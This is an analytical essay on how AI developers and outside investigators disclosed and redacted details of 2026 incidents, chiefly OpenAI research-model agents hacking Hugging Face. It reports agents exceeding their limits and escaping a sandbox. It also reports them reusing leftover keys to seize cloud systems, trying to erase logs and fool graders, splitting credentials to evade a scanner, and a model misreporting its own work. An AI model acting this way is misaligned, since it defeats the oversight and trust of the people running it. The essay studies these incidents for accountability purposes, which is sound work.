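| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates are rough, because the runs were not independent (later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind) and because a true rate of up to about 7% could produce no cases in 44 runs. They are still more informative than the 95% and 5% in the Hugging Face attack, because a reader knows how many runs each model had. OpenAI could have given the same information about its two models, without revealing any budgets, by publishing how many agents of each it had launched, or just the proportion. Anthropic might not have chosen to publish a table that compares its model so unfavourably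 with a competitor's.

AISI has interests too, since it relies on developers to give it models with the classifiers switched off, and it was reporting its own mistake. But it had less reason than a company would to be vague about either model.

Its findings partly support OpenAI's explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. In other runs, the agent went beyond its limits even though it had the instructions it needed. Removing impossible tasks would therefore not have prevented all of this behaviour, and neither would a budget limit based only on how agents behave when they are stuck.

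AISI's published summary contains no token budgets or success rates, so it would not help a laboratory set a token limit. Its main recommendations, which do not depend on those figures, are that evaluators justify internet access each time they grant it, monitor tests as they run, and check that tasks are solvable by the intended route.

An outside tester could fill this gap more easily than a developer. AISI's budgets are not commercial secrets, and its limit of 2.5 million tokens is already public, so it could run several companies' models at a range of budgets and publish the point at which each begins to misbehave. It has already begun to measure how often models take unsanctioned actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), its follow-up to the July incident, tested eight recent models with access to their full chains of thought. But an outside tester cannot measure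 a model that a developer keeps to itself, such as the one that drove the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Capability as advertising

Developers often want people to know how capable their models are, so publishing a high figure in an incident report does not necessarily harm them. The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, though Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators had wondered about this. OpenAI had to stop using its research model and now faces a lawsuit from California, and AISI saw similar behaviour when it had nothing to advertise. But a company reporting a real failure can still choose to include details that make its models look impressive.

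The capability figures in OpenAI's report would have been hard to keep secret for long. By May, AISI had already reported that progress on cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of 8 months, and that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were ahead of even that trend. A rival that read those results would not have been surprised to learn that OpenAI's models could solve most of ExploitGym.

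A developer should therefore apply the deletion test to flattering numbers as well as embarrassing ones. The number of unsolved tasks, 198, passes because it helps explain why agents went looking for help. A single model's score and the cost of each solution would be less necessary, and OpenAI left both out. Those figures may have been less impressive than a total of 700, but they are also what a rival would most want to know, so it is unclear which reason mattered more in leaving them out.

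## Unreleased models revealed by internal testing

OpenAI could leave a single model's score out of its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would have been hard to leave out the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. Customers had an obvious interest in knowing whether the product they used was responsible, and OpenAI could not tell them that it was mostly an unreleased model without also revealing to competitors that the model existed.

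Other developers will probably face the same problem. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will mostly be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, especially during capability tests. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Mint's reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, many of the publicly known incidents involved models that OpenAI had never planned to release.

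Unreleased models do not always behave worse than released ones. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, did the most serious damage. Only one model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic had not released it.

The gap between the models AI laboratories use internally and those they sell may be growing. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies' unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, but harder to control. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), they also said that some of these models might never be released.

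Companies sometimes disclose such models themselves. In the spring, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A company that announces a model's successes cannot easily claim that the model's existence is a secret when the model fails. It has a better case for keeping secret what the model is for, how it differs from earlier ones, and when something like it will go on sale.

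### OpenAI's description, clause by clause

OpenAI described the model behind the intrusion in two sentences, which cover its scale, training and users, and whether OpenAI meant to release it. The deletion test gives a different result for almost every clause.

Rivals gain almost no competitive advantage from knowing that few people used the model. But they can learn that limiting who may use a model does not limit how many agents run, because a few researchers can start thousands. That gives laboratories that exempt small research projects from monitoring a reason to stop, and OpenAI was right to publish how few people had used the model.

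The statement that OpenAI never meant to release the model helps rivals a little, because they can stop preparing for its launch. They could also learn that OpenAI had stopped using it from The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, which reported in late July that the company had mothballed the model. The statement is still worth publishing because it warns other developers that a prototype with no commercial future can do real damage outside the company, so they should contain models properly before considering them for release.

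The clause about training for persistence and collaboration is the one to reword or show to fewer people. OpenAI could have left out the words "among other capabilities" without any loss to readers.

The statement that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. It helps rivals guess where the model's extra ability came from, but it also suggests to other developers that size alone does not explain the behaviour. A laboratory that reserves its strictest isolation for its largest models would have isolated this one no more strictly than a model it already sold.

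That inference depends on the two models having behaved differently, which outsiders cannot check without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If the two models were equally inclined to attack, size could still be the explanation, because both were large enough. Even if one was more inclined than the other, a much smaller model with the same training might lack the skill to do the same harm, so the clause does not show that size is irrelevant.

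OpenAI could not have reworded the warning to keep the secret. "A model no larger than one we sell" would be just as useful to a rival as the original wording. OpenAI could only have published the comparison, withheld it, or shared it with other developers in confidence. Sharing it in confidence seems best, since a laboratory with a size-based rule needs the information and the general public does not.

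### The second internal model

OpenAI's August report also disclosed a second internal model. On 19 July, in a separate test, this model's agents found a signing key and code for forging access credentials that agents had left in the package service's storage during the earlier attacks. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

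OpenAI wrote that the second model was not intended for release, that it came from the same family as "our next model, Astra", and that it was a distinct model with different post-training.

Other developers need to know only that a different model picked up the tools earlier agents had left behind. After an incident, they can then search every shared storage area and replace every key, even if they have already shut down the agents responsible. They can do this without knowing that the second model was related to Astra, so the deletion test would remove that detail and the remark about post-training.

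Those two clauses mattered more to Astra's future customers. If OpenAI had left out the relationship and journalists had found it later, it would have looked like concealment. The remark about post-training was meant to reassure customers, but OpenAI gave no evidence in that passage that Astra's own post-training had removed the behaviour.

By then the relationship gave rivals little help with timing. OpenAI had already named Astra in its August text *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and said that the model might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. The technical report came out 16 days later, and Astra launched eight days after that, as covered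 in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A rival that learned from the word "next" that a launch was close had about a week to use the information.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the first model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which was receiving little traffic. Developers can learn from this to keep a list of every saved version of a model and where it is running. Rivals also learn that the family had several versions, but they would have assumed that anyway.

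### Other unreleased models disclosed in 2026

On 20 July, the day its staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post is about a model OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that disproved the Erdős conjecture. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub.

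In this case, competitors learned more from the incident than from the report. The model had invented a new schedule, which OpenAI calls PowerCool, for reducing the size of the adjustments made during training. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the model's entry, and one of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 while the company Prime Intellect was testing it. These contestants already knew about PowerCool when OpenAI published its post, so leaving it out would not have hidden it from them, but it might have hidden it from readers who did not follow the contest.

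The lessons in the post do not depend on the model's size or on PowerCool. Developers can check whether the documents an agent will read contradict the limits they have set. In another case, the model split a login credential in two so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that monitors should judge a whole sequence of actions as well as each step. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. This last finding could help a rival build a better product, but a developer can hardly explain the remedy without disclosing it.

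Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions whether the model in the 20 July post was the one that broke into Hugging Face. Both were persistent, and OpenAI had restricted access to both. The post reported no serious attempts to get round safeguards since OpenAI restored access several weeks earlier. If it was the same model, that reassurance covered only staff use, and during the same period the model was breaking out of a test that lacked those safeguards. OpenAI could have given each internal model a neutral label and used it in every report, so that readers could connect incidents without learning what the model was for. Rivals could connect them too, but they would mostly learn which models had been involved in incidents.

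In its July disclosure, Anthropic identified the unreleased model only as an "internal research test model" and its latest. The model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application before it stopped. The mistake in the test's internet settings was the same whichever model was involved. Calling the model the latest revealed to rivals that Anthropic was already testing something newer than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used the word to support a hopeful pattern, in which newer models respond better to signs that a target is real, although it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The word also made Anthropic look good, but no developer could change its precautions based on that pattern, so the deletion test would remove "latest".

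GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI had planned to sell it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

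Jain said that the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up too soon, and that developers have to balance avoiding laziness against staying within scope. She did not say that the work on laziness had caused the other problems. Even so, a developer that trains a model to give up less often now has a reason to retest whether it asks for permission, and can do so without knowing the name or launch date of the model Jain described.

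The useful information for rivals was the launch date. They learned that OpenAI would have a gap in its autumn releases, though perhaps a short one, since Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, so a rival that had taken "scrapping" to mean a long delay would have planned badly.

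In another case, a model still in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September by using a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, according to Mint. In a risk report published on 18 November, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Rivals learned how long the pause lasted, but very little about the model.

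| Model | What the developer said it was | Scale | Purpose | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | An internal, general-purpose model | Not given | Working alone for very long periods | Limited internal access restored, no release date |
| OpenAI's model behind the intrusion | An internal-only research prototype | Comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol | Research, with training for persistence and collaboration | Never meant for release, and use stopped in July |
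| OpenAI's model of 19 July | Another internal-only model, related to Astra | Not given | Not given | Not intended for release |
| Anthropic's internal test model | Its latest model at the time | Not in the main text | Research testing | Not in the main text |
| OpenAI's model of 20 September | A research model in training | Not given | Not given | Training of the most capable models paused until 1 October |
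| GPT-6.1 Astra | A named successor to Astra | Not given | Harder tasks without human help, and better writing | October launch dropped |

Only one of the six descriptions gives the model's scale. The others still explain what went wrong, so a developer can usually leave scale out. Including it matters when readers would otherwise assume that a larger model was to blame.

### The gap in reporting duties

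Developers may not have been legally required to report the incidents in the table. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena found that the three laws define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

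OpenAI reported in August that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and logs, and put malicious code into the automated grader's environment, to keep the grader from noticing that they had cheated. They wrote openly about this in their chains of thought. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the record changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The Next Web reported that the outside investigators found agents at both companies had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid people.

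This makes deception easier to argue than it was in July. ExploitGym measures skill at attacking software, so it was probably not a test meant to provoke deception. It is less clear whether the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A regulator could quote OpenAI's own statement that the agents' abilities were "a critical shift in the security landscape". OpenAI could reply that the financial damage was limited and that almost every improvement in AI makes misuse more dangerous. On the facts known in July, a company acting in good faith could have decided it had no duty to report.

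The facts relevant to the question came from a five-week investigation. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a report is meant to produce that information, so a law should not require the company to have it before reporting.

California's law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, whether or not the model is for sale, so the obstacle to reporting there is the definition of an incident. In Europe, the obstacle is that the model was never put on the market. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web pointed out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with its research model. The Act's wording supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for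 research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

OpenAI might have had a duty to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the intrusion because that model was on the market. The duty is uncertain because the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A report limited to GPT-5.6 Sol would also have left out the model that did most of the damage.

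American officials have instead used their general powers of investigation. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. This works only when officials already know about an incident. Hugging Face had announced its break-in, but a company that finds a problem entirely within its own systems may be the only one that knows.

OpenAI has started to disclose incidents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that on 17 September the company disclosed six more cases, in which models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, and if the allegation in California's lawsuit is true, it has left out most of those in which it lost control of its agents.

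### Whether the law should cover internal models

The case for covering internal models is strongest for those that a company never releases, because a rule that begins with a product launch will never apply to them, however dangerous they are. For models that are released, the most useful warning may still come from training or testing, months before the rule takes effect. Arnold and Llerena also argue that governments will struggle to act quickly if they do not know what the most advanced models can do. They want reporting to focus on whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks.

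Companies can object that compulsory reports would expose their research plans. A report on an internal model shows that the model exists and often what the company was testing it for, and a series of reports could show which projects were progressing. The risk of exposure grows with the number of readers. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with governors, legislators and the federal government, and the United States to share some information with its allies, but they also want clear rules on confidentiality.

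Anonymising and combining companies' reports, as some have suggested, would offer little protection in an industry with so few leading developers. Suppose a government announces that one of five companies has reported an incident with an unreleased model. Each of the other four can rule itself out, so it has a one in four chance of guessing correctly. If only two of the five could have built a model with the abilities described, the one that didn't report the incident knows that the other did.

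Periodic reporting would protect schedules better. If companies reported every three months, an official would learn that an intrusion happened between July and September, and a leaked report would not show a rival which week a test was running. Arnold and Llerena support periodic reports mainly because such reports cost companies less and do not encourage rushed assessments before a launch. The most severe incidents would still need a quick response, and a company whose systems have been attacked needs to hear about it before the end of the quarter.

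Reporting duties could also discourage testing. A company that never looks for dangerous behaviour will have less to report, so Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the risk assessments that lead to reports. The current system has a similar fault, because a company that discloses voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, and its rivals can read about its models without revealing anything about their own.

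The objection about research plans is much stronger against compulsory publication than against confidential reporting. OpenAI told the public how large its research model was, what it had trained the model to do, and that another model was related to Astra. A confidential report of the same facts would have revealed nothing to OpenAI's rivals unless it leaked. But it also would not have warned other laboratories, which is why Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to share what they learn with companies that may have the same weakness.

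## What was redacted from the METR and Redwood Research investigation

A developer can also let outsiders read its secrets but let them publish only what it approves. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk and colleagues noted where OpenAI had removed something important, so readers can check which conclusions depend on the missing parts.

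### The terms

The two organisations reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and three investigators started work on its premises that evening. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days there, but it invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The extra visits greatly improved the investigation. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then got about 200 more. They received the full contents of the agents' message board only late on 31 July. When they tried to trace a sample of messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, they could not find most of those agents. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. In mid-August it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that used the main board. In their final check, the investigators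 found that the agents in the combined set of about 1,300 had written well over 95% of the messages.

The investigators warned in their first draft, submitted on 1 August, that they could not draw confident conclusions. The public would have learned less from that draft, even unredacted, than from the redacted report of 26 August.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that it could remove non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the work. When it removed something, it and the investigators tried to agree on wording to show readers that something was missing. OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August. It also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can see where the important redactions are, but not these edits.

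### What OpenAI removed

Wijk and colleagues mark text removed for intellectual property reasons in about a dozen places. Nearly half concern resets. Each agent ran in a container, an isolated software environment that sometimes returned to an earlier state, wiping the agent's recent memory and records.

| What OpenAI removed | What readers get instead | Conclusion affected | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
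| Raw reasoning beyond thirty excerpts | Paraphrases | Why agents joined the attack | Yes, but readers have to trust the investigators' reading |
| Token budgets and other figures on the scale of the tests | "Many days", "many millions of tokens", and labels such as "large budget" | Agents with big budgets organised much of the work | Yes, without a number |
| Parts of some agents' names | "[big]" | One agent coordinated hundreds of others | Yes |
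| How OpenAI trained and used the research model | A sentence saying that OpenAI removed something | Which models took part, and why they cooperated | The first does, and the second stays open |
| How often containers reset, and how resets worked | A chart whose counts may be rounded | How complete the records are, and whether any agent erased its own | The first does, and the second is less certain |
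| How the investigators measured resets and allowed for them | Their results, with tests of accuracy | The order of events | Yes, for large events |

The investigators handled budgets and names well. They replaced each figure with a rough size, so a reader can still see that the coordinator on the message board had an unusually large budget. That agent had put something OpenAI considered secret in its own name, probably the budget itself, since the investigators replaced it with "[big]".

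The figures OpenAI removed were about its own experiments. The investigators still published the speed at which OpenAI let them run GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The report also leaves out the names of some outside services and accounts, without calling them intellectual property. The investigators explain in a footnote that they omitted search terms naming companies that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. This protects those companies, but readers cannot tell how many were left out.

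### Raw reasoning and distillation

The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty. Many of the others are paraphrased in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. The only reason they give is "IP".

The usual commercial reason for guarding this kind of text is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the text. A model's reasoning is more useful for this than its answers, because it shows how the model reached them. Training on it lets the competitor skip some of the expensive reinforcement learning that produced the original model's abilities. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the raw chain of thought.

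Distillation needs a lot of text, however, and a rival could not train a useful model on either 30 or 100 excerpts. If the excerpts average 40 words, 30 come to 1,200 words and 100 come to 4,000, while a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens. Most of the excerpts are also just a sentence or two from the middle of an attempt, without the problem or the solution.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for the limit. Excerpts can include details of tools, budgets and internal systems, so someone has to check each one. Competitors may also learn from their style. The agents reason in clipped notes with few complete sentences, which could be a sign of training that rewards short reasoning, though a competitor can see this as easily in 30 excerpts as in 100.

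The excerpts mainly support the investigators' account of why agents joined the attack. The investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. For about 60, the main motive appeared to be understanding the scorer. These counts come from complete transcripts, so the limit on excerpts did not affect them.

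The redactions did make the findings harder for outsiders to check, and the findings need checking because the investigators did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their analysis, had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk told reporters that the model was "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Readers might notice such a mistake if they could see the original words, but they probably would not notice it in a paraphrase of a summary.

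Publishing another seventy excerpts would have helped only a little, because the investigators would still have chosen them from billions of tokens. A second group of researchers with access to all the transcripts could test the labels properly without OpenAI having to publish any more raw reasoning.

The limit also removed at least one piece of evidence completely. The investigators mention an agent that seemed unsure whether a method of cheating would work. Its reasoning was not among the thirty excerpts, and they did not understand it well enough to risk a paraphrase. Nothing important depends on this agent, but this case shows that paraphrasing works only when the investigators are confident they understand a passage.

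### The research model's training and use

The investigators describe the redaction with the greatest effect in one sentence, which says that OpenAI redacted "some context about how this model was trained and used". The sentence is in their answer to the first of the seven agreed questions, about which models took part and whether OpenAI had deployed them internally or only tested them. The investigators could say that the main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production and had not built to obey every request or to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. They do not say publicly whether staff were using it for their work.

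On the same day, OpenAI itself disclosed that the model had few users and had been trained for persistence and collaboration. Redacting the passage protected nothing if it contained only these facts, and if it contained more, readers do not know what kind of information is missing.

Readers still learned that the model was persistent, because the investigators call it a "highly-persistent internal model", which is OpenAI's own term. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work with others in certain cases, and that this might explain why they followed requests from agents they met on the board. This remark was not redacted, so readers have the warning, but the agreement did not let the investigators check whether the explanation was right.

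### Container resets

OpenAI removed details about resets in more places than details about anything else. Resets affected how much of the agents' activity the investigators could see.

The investigators calculated that resets had erased about 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board, using a method that OpenAI removed from the report. They thought this was too high, for reasons that OpenAI also removed, and settled on 3–4%. Readers still have some basis for judging this correction, because the investigators also picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They found the moment for 93 and linked six more to an agent without finding it. Two messages fell in periods that a reset had erased. This is a small sample, but it fits the lower estimate better than the higher one. Even if the higher one were right, the investigators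 would have seen roughly nine-tenths of the activity.

Readers can rely on the chart of resets for the timing of each wave but not for its exact size, because the investigators say they may have rounded the counts in a way they intentionally do not describe.

Resets matter more to whether any agent erased parts of its own records. Some wanted to, and the investigators found no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July. But a reset wipes recent records, so an agent could have succeeded without leaving a trace. The investigators were fairly confident that none had, because the agents had a long history of failures. They also did not think the removed details were material. Readers cannot check this without knowing how often containers reset and why.

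A rival could learn from these details how reliably OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents at once. An attacker, or a future model whose training text included the report, might learn how to predict or cause a reset. That security risk seems a better reason for secrecy than intellectual property, the only reason the report gives. If OpenAI had cited security, other developers running similar systems would have had a stronger case for asking to see the details in confidence.

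OpenAI also redacted the adjustment for resets from the description of how the investigators dated each action. The investigators could still publish accuracy tests of the method. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The tests were weighted towards parts of the transcripts with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The order of the main events is therefore reliable, but the exact time of an isolated action may not be. Readers can judge this from the published results without knowing how the adjustment works.

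### What the redaction summary statement certifies

The first page of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR calls this a redaction summary statement. It serves a similar purpose to an auditor's opinion, which investors rely on because they cannot inspect a company's books themselves.

The statement is most useful when a company removes something important and will not agree to any wording that reveals the omission. The investigators would then have to qualify the statement, which would warn readers without revealing what was removed.

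| What the company removes | Does the text mention it? | Summary statement |
|---|---|---|
| Something important, with agreed wording to describe the gap | Yes | Clean |
| Something important, with no agreed wording | No | Qualified |
| Something that does not matter to the conclusions | Not necessarily | Clean |

A clean statement can therefore be accurate even if some redactions are unmarked. The statement also covers only the investigators' own conclusions. They considered the details of resets unimportant for understanding the incident, and they may be right, but a laboratory designing its own containers could still want those details. The deletion test would account for that laboratory's needs, unlike the summary statement.

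It is still valuable because three named people who had seen the unredacted material staked their reputations on it. Outsiders cannot do that, and few people would believe a company that vouched for itself.

METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms for another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary cannot tell how much, if anything, OpenAI removed. Both organisations said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

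### What the scope left out

The investigators had agreed not to study how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI did not need to redact anything about it. The summary statement does not cover subjects outside the agreement.

On 28 July, the day before that agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation requires, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI provided much less than METR had called for.

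| What METR wanted investigators to have | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity within the agreed dates |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Nothing |
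| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing |

The agreement also excluded the questions of whether the intrusion was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Customers would want to know whether the research model might have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models, but the investigators could not examine that either.

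OpenAI asked for one addition, a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. This was reasonable, given the benchmark's impossible tasks. But it meant the investigators examined a possible cause in a benchmark OpenAI had not created, though they could not examine OpenAI's own training.

The date range was narrow as well. Although the agreed period began on 26 June, almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators received one transcript from June, because they asked for it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and a shorter summary by Wijk and colleagues both give the period as 7 to 13 July. The first message boards in May and the takeover of part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July fell outside the agreed period.

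A company can protect its training methods more effectively by narrowing an investigation's scope than by redacting the report. If the investigators had been free to study the training, OpenAI would probably have removed much of what they wrote, and the redaction marks would have shown readers roughly how much. Because the scope excluded training, there was nothing about it to redact. Readers know about the excluded subjects only because the agreement allowed the investigators to list them.

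METR itself had made one good argument for a narrow scope, that a full investigation could take weeks or months and a smaller one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators published four weeks after signing the agreement. But a narrow report is easier to defend when a wider one follows, and neither organisation has announced a report about the training.

### The *Frontier Risk Report*

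METR had used a different arrangement for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The report concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that would be very hard to stop.

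METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public facts METR could use. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Until a company approved the release of non-public information, it could leave the investigation for any reason without METR disclosing that it had left. Companies could also have details removed or made anonymous. METR noted this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

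Keeping the companies anonymous does little harm to the safety lesson. The Decoder counted 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and an engineer can guard against most such behaviour without knowing which company observed it. Anonymity does more harm to customers and regulators, who have to decide which companies to trust.

Silent withdrawal can do more harm because it can distort the overall findings. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, METR finds a serious problem at three, and two of those three leave. The published report would then cover eight companies and describe a serious problem at one, a rate of about 13% instead of 30%. Every sentence in it could be true, and METR could attach a clean summary statement. There is no evidence that any company left the real assessment, but the terms would have prevented METR from disclosing a withdrawal.

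OpenAI could not have withdrawn silently in August, because it had already announced that METR would assess its models' behaviour. An outside assessor can guard against silent withdrawal by having the company announce the project before work begins. A company is more likely to agree to this after a public incident than before a routine assessment, when nobody expects a report.

### Reputation and access

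Critics of the August investigation objected more to OpenAI's control than to any single redaction. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the scope to one week, and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Some readers argued online that a report should not be called independent if the company it examines can cut the text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some of these readers suspected OpenAI of protecting research secrets about its internal model, and others thought it was covering up as much as it could.

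If OpenAI meant the redactions to protect its reputation, they were not very effective. The published report shows that the agents almost never considered alerting a person and none did so, that OpenAI's own model was an unreliable analyst, and that the first set of transcripts covered less than a third of the activity. The paraphrases of the agents' reasoning remove the exact words but keep the embarrassing substance. The agents' messages to one another are often just as embarrassing, yet OpenAI allowed them to appear word for word with small omissions. This suggests that OpenAI was mainly worried about disclosing its models' reasoning text and the details of its experiments.

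The outside report was also more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had no such restrictions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, a blogger who follows AI closely wrote that OpenAI's report disappointed him. He thought it mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the investigators' account much more alarming.

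The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the subjects the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it handled the early warnings. Both could embarrass the company without revealing how it trains models. OpenAI discussed them in its own report and accepted some criticism. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. Readers still have to rely on OpenAI's account of that work, and they cannot tell how much OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone softened the investigators' text.

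METR says it accepts such terms because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about their failures. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked.

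METR does not appear to depend on OpenAI for money. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, far more than the $400,000 in computing credits. But only OpenAI could provide access to its transcripts, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the company however well funded it is.

The Straits Times reports that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Outside evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks help explain why OpenAI kept the raw transcripts on its own premises, but not why a company should choose which questions investigators may ask.

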